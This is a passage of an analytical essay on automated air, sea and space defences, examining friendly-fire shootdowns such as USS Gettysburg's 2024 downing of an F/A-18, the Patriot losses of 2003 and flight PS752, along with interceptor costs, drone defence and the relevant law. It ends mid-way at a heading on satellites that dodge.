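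**The night.** The Houthis hit back sooner than the crew expected. The group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, an official told TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders gave some returning strike jets a new task, defending the group, which surprised the cruiser's captain. According to Air Force Times, observers on Gettysburg later believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Shukla and Air Force Times give these times, in Universal Time, three hours behind the local clock:

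| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | Gettysburg loses Link 16, the data link on which ships and aircraft share their positions. It returns shortly after 21:00. |
| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft lands. Some defending fighters, refuelling jets and a radar aircraft are still flying. |
| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two approaching tracks. |
| 23:24 or 23:25 | The cruiser announces by voice that it is engaging the first track, and fires. |
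| About 40 seconds later | It fires at the second track. |
| Until about 23:30 | A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us", but the carrier group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire. |

The first jet was flying at 300 knots (154 metres a second) and passing through 2,000 feet on its way to land. That is about half the speed of a typical subsonic anti-ship missile and far higher than a sea-skimming one flies. The public version of the investigation does not establish what speed and height the cruiser's crew saw on their screens, or whether anyone compared them with those of a missile. The cruiser's helicopter was also approaching the deck, and nobody warned the helicopter's crew about the launches.

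According to The Aviationist, four problems coincided: a new watch was taking over, the helicopter's landing had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage, the radar aircraft had a radar fault, and the ship's IFF was not working properly. The jets therefore appeared as "unknown". Shukla writes that the watch officer's log had recorded an average of eleven IFF failures a day in the preceding week, and that reports of the five failures in the last five hours never reached the group's commanders. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on duty did not know the IFF was down. A Navy officer told TWZ that the software problem behind the failure also affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

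Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described an automatic safeguard that should have prevented the shot. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which appeared months before the investigation, he explains that the system sends an IFF challenge before every missile launch and refuses to fire if a friendly reply comes back. If the ship's own equipment loses that reply, the safeguard does not block the shot. Eyer also heard that one operator had received a friendly reply earlier, and that another had recognised the jet by its radar signals but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. His account relies on unnamed people, so these details are less certain than the official findings.

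Shukla names the anti-air warfare commander, the tactical action officer and the ship's captain as the people involved in the decision to fire. They had a minute or two to decide. Earlier Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors only seconds (Fortune, 2024), which may have made a quick shot seem natural. Investigators blamed the captain most, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information he had. They also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident, and that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. This is a demanding standard for the admiral, who had about 40 seconds to learn of the first mistake and prevent another.

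The investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). This was an indirect form of automation bias, as no computer is known to have identified the jets as missiles. The crew assumed that the IFF and Link 16 were working, and so took the absence of a friendly signal as evidence of an enemy. Eyer defends the captain on the grounds that the Navy delivered software with undisclosed faults. That excuses the captain for not knowing the cause, but the symptoms had been logged aboard his own ship every day. A rule requiring a second source of identification whenever the IFF had failed within the last day would have addressed both the crew's overreliance on the technology and the undisclosed faults.

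Machines detected and tracked the jets, sent the IFF challenge and guided the missiles after launch. People mistook the jets for cruise missiles, decided to fire and announced it on the radio. No published account describes an automatic rule firing the missiles. Gettysburg therefore had humans in the loop, with more time to decide than many systems allow, and the incident still ended in friendly fire. A narrow automatic rule like the invented one above would not have fired on the jets, but the wider version for drones would have.

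It is unclear whether anyone stopped the second missile. AP reports that the ship stopped it, while The Washington Times (2025) writes that it deactivated before impact. The jet's crew accelerated and watched the missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. If a person aborted the missile, the last point of control worked once that night; if not, the crew survived because of the pilot's flying and luck.

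By the published count, the group destroyed four real threats and fired on two friendly targets, so a third of its known targets were friendly. The real share could be lower because the count leaves out any shots at real threats that missed. A German warship in the same campaign also fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake in February 2024, and the missiles failed to reach it only because of a technical fault in the ship's radar, according to Business Insider.

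### What makes the sea easier, and what makes it harder

Many of the problems that automated defences face on land don't arise at sea. There are no walls to hide behind, few people live or work near the ship, and hardly anything harmless looks like a missile skimming the waves at 300 metres a second. The crew are also in danger themselves, so they have a strong interest in a defence that works, and they can notice when it behaves strangely, repair it or switch it off.

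A sea-skimming missile can stay below a ship's radar horizon until it is perhaps a minute and a half away. A diagram in *Theater Air Defense Cornerstones* (2000) shows how crowded the area around a carrier group can be, with commercial air lanes, merchant ships, friendly air defence units and returning strike aircraft. The jet that USS Gettysburg destroyed in 2024 was also returning, after refuelling other aircraft. Returning aircraft can be hard to distinguish from a threat by position alone, because both fly toward the ships, often from the direction of the enemy.

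Small boats, like people at a border fence, are harder to identify as threats than missiles are. A fishing boat and a boat full of explosives can have the same size, speed and course. The newest version of Phalanx has a camera and can fire at surface targets, but crews have less reason to let it fire at boats automatically. A boat travelling at 40 knots takes more than three minutes to cover four kilometres, so the crew has time to hail it, fire a warning shot and ask the captain whether to attack. They would run short of time only if many boats approached at once.

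### The law of self-defence at sea

A state may defend itself against an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and an attack on a warship can count as one. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that mining a single military vessel could be enough. But the court rejected the American justification for attacking Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for the attacks on ships. A ship needs no such proof to shoot down a missile in flight, since the missile is dangerous whoever launched it.

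US rules of engagement oblige a commander to defend the unit against a hostile act or a demonstration of hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, so a captain may fire before the other side does. For a missile on a collision course, speed and path provide nearly all the evidence needed. For an aircraft or boat that has not fired, the captain must infer the crew's intent, and an attacker, a lost pilot or a fisherman could all approach in the same way. In 2012, guards on the American supply ship Rappahannock fired on a boat that had come close off Dubai, killing an Indian fisherman. A doctrine statement that engages aircraft or boats for coming too close uses nearness as evidence of hostile intent, which is much weaker evidence than the speed and path that Phalanx uses.

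Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, warships may pass through international straits in their normal manner, provided they do not threaten the bordering states, and those states may not suspend the passage. In the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949, the International Court of Justice held that British warships had not violated Albania's sovereignty by passing with their crews at action stations, because Albanian guns had fired on British ships there a few months before. A captain can therefore argue that a ship may pass with its automatic defences switched on and its guns in their normal position. An automatic rule with a radius of 30 kilometres is harder to justify in a strait, because it could cover another country's coast, harbours and airport.

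Navies also announce warning zones, where they ask ships and aircraft to keep away or identify themselves. A zone can reduce the friendly traffic that a defence must sort through, but entering it does not make an airliner a lawful target. The *San Remo Manual* (1994), in which a group of legal experts restated the law of naval warfare, holds that a warring state has the same duties inside a zone as outside it. People may never receive the warning. Flight 655 was in an established civilian air corridor, and most of the radio challenges went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not pick up. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

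### Ships without a crew

Navies are building ships that sail with nobody aboard. An American test vessel, Ranger, launched a long-range SM-6 missile in 2021. The US Navy's Defiant, which dates from 2025, was designed without living space. Anti-ship missiles reach such ships just as quickly as crewed ones, so the short time to respond is still a reason to automate their defenses, but protecting a crew is not.

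The earlier formula for the firing threshold weighs deaths from a wrong shot against deaths from a missed missile. If nobody is aboard and the ship protects nobody else, a missed missile kills no one, so the threshold rises to 100%. On this measure, the ship should never fire at anything that might have people in it. It could still fire at tracks that are too fast and too low to be a crewed aircraft, and it could jam and launch decoys freely.

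Supporters of stronger defences have two good replies. An uncrewed ship may be escorting a crewed one, and a missile it lets past can then kill hundreds of people, so the threshold for firing falls again. The uncrewed ship may also carry expensive weapons that the fleet will need later in a war. The second reply means risking strangers' lives to protect equipment, which governments have sometimes refused to do. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a strike that he had been told might kill 150 people, saying it would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

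Removing the crew weakens the legal right to self-defence less than the moral argument for it, because the right belongs to the state as well as to the sailors. An uncrewed ship may not legally be a warship, however. The Law of the Sea Convention requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, and lawyers disagree on whether people at a console ashore meet this requirement. Even if they do, force must be necessary and proportionate, and lethal force is harder to justify as necessary when the alternative is losing a machine.

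An uncrewed ship is more likely to be boarded than attacked with missiles. In 2022 Iranian forces towed American sailing drones in the Gulf and the Red Sea, and released them after US warships arrived. An automatic gun that fired at the boarders would have killed people to protect small, unarmed vessels, and the nearest person able to stop it would have been a remote operator connected by radio. A navy can avoid most of this problem by letting guns on uncrewed ships fire automatically only at missiles, and by setting them to hold fire against boats and people whenever the radio link fails.

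## How airspace is defended automatically

A gun set to fire automatically only at missiles may still fire at an aircraft if its computer misidentifies the aircraft as a missile. American Patriot batteries had a similar restriction during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board, they were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they were not assigned to shoot down aircraft. Twice, they shot down friendly jets that had been misidentified as missiles, killing three aircrew.

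### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a control van, where two people ran engagements in 2003. A battalion command post supervises several batteries. The radar scans one sector of the sky. When it detects an object, the computer starts tracking it and compares its speed, height and path with stored profiles of aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles. The battery also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. For a ballistic missile, the computer predicts the point of impact and checks whether the battery is assigned to defend it. The computer then chooses a launcher and calculates when to fire.

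A crew can set Patriot to automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic mode for aircraft, which makes sense because ballistic missiles arrive faster and have nobody aboard. With these settings, the computer's classification of a target also determines whether a human must order the launch. If the computer mistakes a jet for a ballistic missile, Patriot can fire on it without a human order.

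Patriot did well against real missiles in 2003. The Board judged eight of the nine American engagements of ballistic missiles successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The missiles were in some ways easier targets than Iraq's Scuds had been in 1991, because they were slow and did not break up in flight. But the coalition tried to hit them high up in case they carried chemical warheads, which made the task harder. The other two American engagements destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18.

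### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British inquiry's findings. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning local time. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The descent matched the stored profile for such a missile, and there was no reply to the IFF challenge. The crew fired, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado.

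Ground crew had checked the aircraft's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a failed power supply, and some such failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The crew did not know that they needed to use the procedures for flying home without IFF.

The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Loading them would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1 despite the fault, and a power supply failure could have stopped its replies in both modes.

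The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from the wider air picture, not that its computer fired by itself. The inquiry attributes the launch to the crew and does not say which mode the system was in, while the Board describes the wartime protocol in general as largely automatic.

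FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the crew were watching up to 50 tracks and had engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. It describes the operators as newly trained. The Ministry of Defence says they were fully trained, but to recognise generic threats rather than Iraq's specific threats or false alarms. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

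Waiting would have carried a smaller risk here than in the defence of a city, because an anti-radiation missile threatens a radar and the few soldiers near it. If a hit would have killed three soldiers and a wrong shot would kill two airmen, the firing threshold under the earlier formula is 40%, compared with 1% for Bertuccelli's missile aimed at thousands of people. Losing the radar would also have exposed other troops to ballistic missiles, which lowers the threshold somewhat, but it is still hard to justify the same "engage early" habit for both kinds of target.

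*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats the accident as a failure of control rather than a series of component failures. In McCarthy's analysis, the battery relied solely on Mode 4 to identify friendly aircraft, and when that failed it had no alternative, although planners could have provided one. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, but the people who set them had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were.

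### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Eleven days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. Each unit's report made the others more confident. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

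The three crews' agreement was weak evidence because the batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and the command centre relied on their reports. Information from a radar aircraft, or from a ground controller who knew the Navy's flight plan, would have been more useful than a report from another Patriot crew.

Accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. Central Command's summary describes an order to launch. In Hawley's later account, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" only as a preparation, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but Central Command disciplined nobody. The finding is compatible with Hawley's version but does not confirm it, because the summary gave no detail. The summary also did not explain how a jet could be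 mistaken for a much faster missile, and the press accounts leave out the state of the jet's IFF.

On 25 March an American F-16 pilot attacked a friendly Patriot radar that had targeted the aircraft. According to the Board, the pilot believed the radar was an enemy missile site.

### What the Board advised and what changed

Warnings came in a joint exercise in March 2000, when Patriot targeted friendly aircraft "on two occasions", according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Hawley adds that the Army assumed operators would make up for the system's known trouble with classification and never tested that assumption.

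Besides poor IFF and too much automation, the Board criticised the links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships. These systems could not routinely share and match their tracks, though planners tended to assume they did, and a battery could be "very much alone". The full report is classified, but Hawley quotes its advice to train crews on confusing scenarios that contain surprises. The Board also expected Patriot to evolve by about 2015 into the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), which was to have radars that covered the full circle and much better connections to other units.

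FlightGlobal reports that Britain's Royal Air Force responded to the IFF fault with a plan to refit its whole fleet of Tornado GR4s with new equipment by mid-2007. The head of its Strike Command also recommended an IFF check with a control centre after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

The American changes were slower. The United States decided in 2011 not to buy MEADS and instead developed the Integrated Battle Command System, a command network that lets a battery use tracks from other units' radars. The network reached its first operational stage in 2023 and addresses the isolation that the Board described. Changes to operator training were slower still. After the 2006 trial of new Patriot software, the Army's evaluators concluded that it required more of operators than the training standard prepared them for. Hawley writes that this problem was mostly ignored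 in the request to release the software.

### Three jets over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait within a short time. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Many people suspected a Patriot system because Patriots had shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

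Evidence soon suggested that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down the three US F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* quotes a former fighter pilot who thought the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti jet may have launched three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes a video, probably genuine but unconfirmed, in which the two types of jet are close enough to appear in the same frame.

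If this account is right, the pilot who made the mistake was close enough to see the aircraft. Pilots are normally supposed to send an IFF challenge first, then look at the aircraft if they get no friendly reply. It is not known whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. Another former pilot told TWZ that one accidental launch was conceivable, but not three. A ground controller might have led the Kuwaiti pilot to expect an enemy, though the former pilot considered even that barely plausible. Kuwaiti forces had good reason to be tense, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

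No inquiry had publicly settled the matter by the autumn. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses, and Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote on 24 September that the cause of the misidentification was still not fully clear. The incident does not belong in a list of Patriot's errors, and until investigators publish a finding, it is only weak evidence that a human eye is an unreliable last check.

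An American F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 may be another case of friendly fire. The pilot survived. Two days later, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter* that friendly fire was one possible cause under investigation. President Trump said that a mechanical fault was another. In i24NEWS's *US military examines possible friendly fire in F-16 crash off Oman* (2026), an American official says that near misses with friendly fire have been common around the strait, partly because aircraft operate so close to missiles and drones.

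### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752. The Boeing 737 had taken off a few minutes earlier, and all 176 people aboard died. Iran was expecting American retaliation, and its crews were on alert for cruise missiles.

Iran's civil aviation authority published its final report in March 2021, which found that the crew had moved their vehicle and failed to realign its radar with true north, leaving an error of more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the command centre. The rules required him to hold fire unless ordered to shoot, but he fired less than a minute after detecting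 the aircraft.

In June 2021, a Canadian government forensic team reported that it had found no evidence that anyone had planned to destroy the airliner. It held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible, not only the operator, and criticised Iran for leaving much unexplained. The misalignment is only a partial explanation. It would have made the target's direction appear wrong, but not its height or its steady climb, and cruise missiles approach low. Other airliners had left the same airport that morning.

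Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, which fits the Iranian account that the operator made every decision. A "hold fire" rule existed, but it failed because one person could break it. A physical lock that needed a code from the command centre would have prevented the launch, but it would also have disarmed the unit whenever the radio failed, possibly during a real attack.

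Like the battery that shot down the Tornado, this unit was cut off from anyone with a better picture of the airspace. Both crews still had the authority or the physical ability to fire after losing their best means of checking a target. An isolated unit could work under narrower rules than a connected one, such as firing only at objects too fast to be aircraft. That rule would have saved the Tornado and the airliner, but it would also let subsonic cruise missiles through, so commanders would have to accept that gap or cover it with another battery.

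### Rockets that Iron Dome ignores

The main difficulty for Israel's Iron Dome is usually the number of rockets. Like base defences, it predicts where rockets will land, and it saves interceptors by not firing at those heading for open ground.

Israel's military counted 1,506 rockets fired from Gaza during eight days of fighting in November 2012. Of these, 152 failed at launch, 875 fell in open areas, 58 hit built-up areas and Iron Dome destroyed 421. Nearly two-thirds of the rockets that flew therefore needed no response. An interceptor is commonly estimated to cost about $50,000, so shooting at those 875 as well would have cost about $44 million, and some batteries might have run out of interceptors. The physicist Theodore Postol has argued that far fewer of the interceptions destroyed the rocket's warhead than Israel reported, but this would not change the amount saved by not firing at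 rockets that fell in open areas.

The rule depends on a map on which people have marked the places worth defending. Israel's military treated some Bedouin villages in the Negev desert, which the state does not officially recognise, as open ground. In July 2014 a rocket killed a man in one of them, near Dimona, though the computer may have predicted the impact point perfectly. To judge such a system, an outside reviewer would need to see the map as well as the software.

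In March 2018 a false alarm led Iron Dome to launch about 20 interceptors at machine-gun bullets fired in Gaza. The army blamed a sensitive setting. Nobody was hurt, and the interceptors cost about $1 million in total, at $50,000 each. A state can tolerate more errors of this kind than errors involving aircraft, so it can reasonably set a lower threshold for firing at small objects on a rocket's path.

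### Cheap drones, costly interceptors

Because a drone can change course, a defence must treat most drones as threats. Attackers can also afford many of them. Russia and Iran use the Shahed, a propeller drone that carries explosives, flies at about 50 metres a second and costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. A modern Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, or 80 to 200 times as much.

That ratio can mislead, because spending $4 million to save a power station is worthwhile whatever the drone cost. Supply is a tighter limit than cost. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, while Ukraine's air force counted more than 6,000 long-range attack drones and decoys in July of that year. Even if every interceptor hit, a year's production would have stopped about three days of that month's attacks and left none for ballistic missiles.

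Ukraine has turned to interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. A pilot steers many models using an onboard camera, and on some, software takes over for the final approach. AP reported in November 2025 that Poland and Romania were deploying Merops, an American system whose small interceptors use AI to navigate when an enemy jams communications. If an interceptor costs $2,500 and half of them hit, destroying an attacking drone costs $5,000 on average, which is less than the attacking drone costs.

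In the Gulf in 2026, defenders also used crewed aircraft, and if the reports about Kuwait are right, a fighter hunting drones destroyed three friendly jets. Sending aircraft after drones puts friendly tracks among the hostile ones. Interceptor drones reduce that danger, because a mistaken collision between two drones kills nobody in the air, but they do not remove it. Small private aeroplanes and the old propeller trainers from which Ukrainian crews shoot at drones fly at about the speed of a Shahed, so defenders cannot tell them apart from a Shahed by speed and height.

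### The Intelic test

In late September 2026 the Dutch company Intelic tested software that joins these steps together. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, relaying Reuters, gives this sequence:

1. A radar detected a drone that was playing the part of an enemy.
2. Intelic's software, Nexus, combined data from several companies' radars, sensors and cameras and classified the object as hostile.
3. A reconnaissance drone flew out, and its image recognition confirmed that the object was an enemy drone.
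4. A person in a mobile command post decided to launch.
5. An AI-guided interceptor drone flew to the target and intercepted it.

Maurits Korthals Altes, who founded and runs Intelic, says the process could be fully autonomous. This seems plausible, because machines did every step except the fourth.

The reconnaissance drone's extra look at the target is the best part of the design. A camera and a radar fail for different reasons, so the image provides an independent check, which the battery that shot down the Tornado lacked. Fog, darkness or an unfamiliar model of drone could weaken that check. The reported test involved one simulated target. To find out whether the software could safely make the launch decision, Intelic or its customers would have to test it with friendly drones, light aircraft and large birds in the same airspace, and count wrong launches as well as hits.

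Intelic argues that automation saves time. Its engineer Anika Kempter says that in Ukraine, communication between people can take several minutes between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. A Shahed flies nine kilometres in three minutes. An interceptor that starts nine kilometres behind it and flies at 80 metres a second needs another five minutes to catch up, and the Shahed flies a further 15 kilometres in that time.

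But most of that delay comes from passing messages, which software can speed up while a person still makes the decision. If the network puts the track, the camera image and a recommended interceptor on one screen within seconds, and a person takes 10 seconds to approve the launch, the Shahed flies 500 metres in that time. Korthals Altes's stronger example is the jet-powered drone, which may leave a soldier only a few seconds to decide whether to shoot. A large raid of slow drones could also overwhelm the person approving launches.

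LB.ua reports that Ukraine is already introducing Intelic's command software on the battlefield, where it complements Delta, the Ukrainian military's own system. This does not show that Ukraine lets Intelic's software launch interceptors without approval.

Unlike a shell, an interceptor drone can also be called off after launch. During a two-minute flight, it can send pictures to its operator, who can stop the attack if the target proves to be friendly. The operator loses this control if the enemy jams the link. A cautious design would break off the attack when the connection fails, unless the operator had already confirmed the target. But jamming is one of the main reasons for putting AI on interceptors, so some buyers will want the drone to continue the attack without a link.

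### The law on airliners

After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, killing 269 people, states amended the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Article 3 bis bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but does not affect their rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence. Another article preserves states' freedom of action in wartime, but the law of armed conflict then protects an airliner as a civilian object unless it is being used for military purposes.

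An automatic system must never target an aircraft only because it fails to reply. Airliners do not carry the encrypted military IFF that identifies friendly aircraft. They normally answer civilian codes, but their transponders can fail. A system that fires on everything without a friendly reply would treat an airliner with a faulty transponder as an enemy, while one that fires only on objects that fly like ballistic missiles would not. The former pilot who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine applied the same principle to human pilots, saying that an aircraft merely flying without a transponder signal has shown no hostile intent.

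The hardest exception is an airliner that hijackers mean to crash into a city. Germany passed a law allowing its air force to shoot down such a plane, but the Constitutional Court overturned the law in 2006 because the law treated innocent passengers as mere objects. Other states still allow a shootdown, usually leaving the decision to a very senior official. A stored profile could not identify this case, because a hijacked airliner may fly just like one with a sick pilot.

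Courts and international bodies have begun to apply these rules to air defences. In May 2025 the council of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization found that Russia had breached its duties when a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought a case against Iran over flight PS752 before the same council in 2024.

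### Closing the sky

The Chicago Convention lets states close their airspace to keep airliners out of danger. This is the surest way to reduce the number of friendly aircraft that a false alarm could endanger, and it requires no new technology. Before MH17 was hit, Ukraine had closed the airspace over its eastern region below 32,000 feet, but the airliner was flying at 33,000 feet. The Dutch Safety Board concluded in 2015 that Ukraine had enough reason to close the airspace completely.

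Iran did not close its airspace on the night PS752 was shot down. A state about to attack may keep its airspace open to avoid warning the enemy, but Iran's missiles had landed hours before the airliner took off. The US aviation authority had barred American airlines from the area about two and a half hours before the flight left. Closing an airport costs money and strands passengers, and officials tend to put it off until the danger is certain. A state could reduce the temptation to delay by requiring that no air-defence battery near an airport go on high alert until civilian controllers have stopped departures.

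Drones make closing airspace to civilian flights more disruptive. A ballistic missile raid is over in minutes, while a Shahed drone launched 600 kilometres away takes more than three hours to arrive, and raids can come every night. On 25 December 2024, Russian air defences were firing at Ukrainian drones near Grozny when an Azerbaijan Airlines jet approached. The damaged aircraft crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. The following October, President Putin acknowledged that Russian missiles had exploded close to the aircraft.

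### Debris and the defence of cities

Targets hit by air defences fall to the ground, and so do interceptors that miss. In November 2022 a stray Ukrainian air defence missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. The Russian drones that entered Poland in September 2025 hurt nobody. The worst damage in that incident was to a house in Wyryki, and a Polish minister said that a missile from a Polish aircraft had probably caused it.

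Intercepting a weapon over a city is worthwhile only if the falling debris is expected to do less harm than the weapon's impact would. This is nearly always true of a ballistic missile aimed at an apartment block. With a small decoy drone that has no warhead, a gunner might do better to hold fire until it has crossed the suburbs. But crews can seldom tell a decoy from an armed drone, and a drone they let pass may turn back. Intercepting the threat further out, over fields or water, eases the problem but leaves a person less time to decide.

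Effective air defences can make restraint easier. In April 2024 Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which reported that it and its partners had intercepted 99% of them. The United States urged Israel not to escalate, and Israel responded with a small strike. That October, more Iranian missiles got through, and Israel's response was much larger. A government clearly has more freedom to wait when few of its people have been killed, but two cases cannot isolate the effect of the defences, and Israel had other reasons for acting differently.

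A state with good air defences also has more freedom to keep fighting, because its population suffers less and its leaders come under less pressure to end the war. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes Iran's attacks on the Gulf states in 2026 as an attempt to make them press President Trump to stop. Every successful interception protected civilians, but it also weakened that pressure and removed one reason to negotiate. The effect can reverse when interceptors run short. A state that expects its defences to fail within a week has a strong motive to destroy the enemy's launchers before then.

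## How automated defence works in space

Armed forces have automated surveillance and missile warning in space far more than the use of weapons. American satellites have detected missile launches by their engine heat since the 1970s, and computers on the ground track tens of thousands of objects in orbit. Much less is public about weapons. On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, said for the first time that the United States has "space control weapons" in orbit. Aviation Week's *U.S. Has Space Weapons On Orbit Now, Air Force Secretary Says* (2026) reports that he did not disclose whether they work by physical impact or other means, such as jamming. The Air Force also withheld their number and deployment date, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. reconoce por primera vez que tiene armas de control espacial* (2026). According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ xác nhận triển khai vũ khí trong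 không gian*, a Space Force spokesperson said commanders could use them for attack as well as defence. None of these accounts indicates whether the weapons can act without a human order.

Interceptors that would shoot down missiles from orbit are still prototypes. China reportedly tested one in October 2026, and the United States plans a first test in 2028. Scoles (2026) writes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that the planned American constellation does not yet exist.

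### Four functions

"Automated space defence" can refer to four functions, and a false alarm does far more harm in some than in others.

| Function | What the system does by itself | Status in December 2026 | Likely result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch warning | Detects a rocket's heat and predicts its path | In service | Needless alerts and sheltering |
| Tracking objects in orbit | Matches sightings to a catalogue and predicts close approaches | In service | Wasted attention |
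| Self-protection | Moves the satellite, closes a shutter or shuts down a sensor | In service against collisions; mostly secret against attack | Lost fuel or a gap in coverage |
| Orbiting interceptors | Choose a target and launch a weapon at it | Prototypes | A destroyed rocket, possibly with a crew aboard |

Warning and tracking only supply information, which a person can question before anyone acts, as a Soviet officer did during the false missile alarm of 1983. The other two functions change something in orbit, and an interceptor launch is the only action that cannot be undone.

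### Orbits, fuel and contact with the ground

A satellite 300 kilometres up travels at about 7.7 kilometres a second and circles the Earth in 90 minutes. Its path is so regular that a rival with radar or telescopes can predict where it will be the next day. It must burn fuel to change its path, and it usually cannot replace that fuel.

The cost of a manoeuvre depends heavily on how early it begins. If a satellite speeds up or slows down by 10 centimetres a second, it will be about 13 kilometres from its expected position 12 hours later, because the new orbit takes a slightly different time to complete. After ten minutes the difference is only about 60 metres. To move one kilometre in two minutes, the satellite must change its speed by about 8 metres a second, which takes some 80 times as much fuel. Tilting its orbit by 10 degrees takes about 1,350 metres a second. The rocket equation converts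 these speeds into fuel:

Fuel mass = mass without fuel × (*e*^(speed change ÷ exhaust speed) − 1)

With an exhaust speed of 3,000 metres a second, the two-minute dodge uses fuel equal to 0.3% of the satellite's mass, while the 10-degree tilt uses fuel equal to 57%. Dodging also works poorly against a weapon that can steer. In *Space-based Missile Defense*, Wright (2026) doubts that a large satellite could outmanoeuvre a small homing interceptor.

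Gaps in contact are a bigger problem than signal delay for a person supervising an orbiting weapon from the ground. A radio signal takes 0.12 seconds to reach a satellite in geostationary orbit, much less time than a person needs to read the message. But a satellite 500 kilometres up is above the horizon of any one ground station for at most 12 minutes of its 95-minute orbit, and many of its orbits miss the station altogether. Relay satellites can fill the gaps unless somebody jams them. The supervisor cannot intervene when the link fails, so the weapon's designers have to decide beforehand what it may do until contact returns.

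### Satellites that dodge

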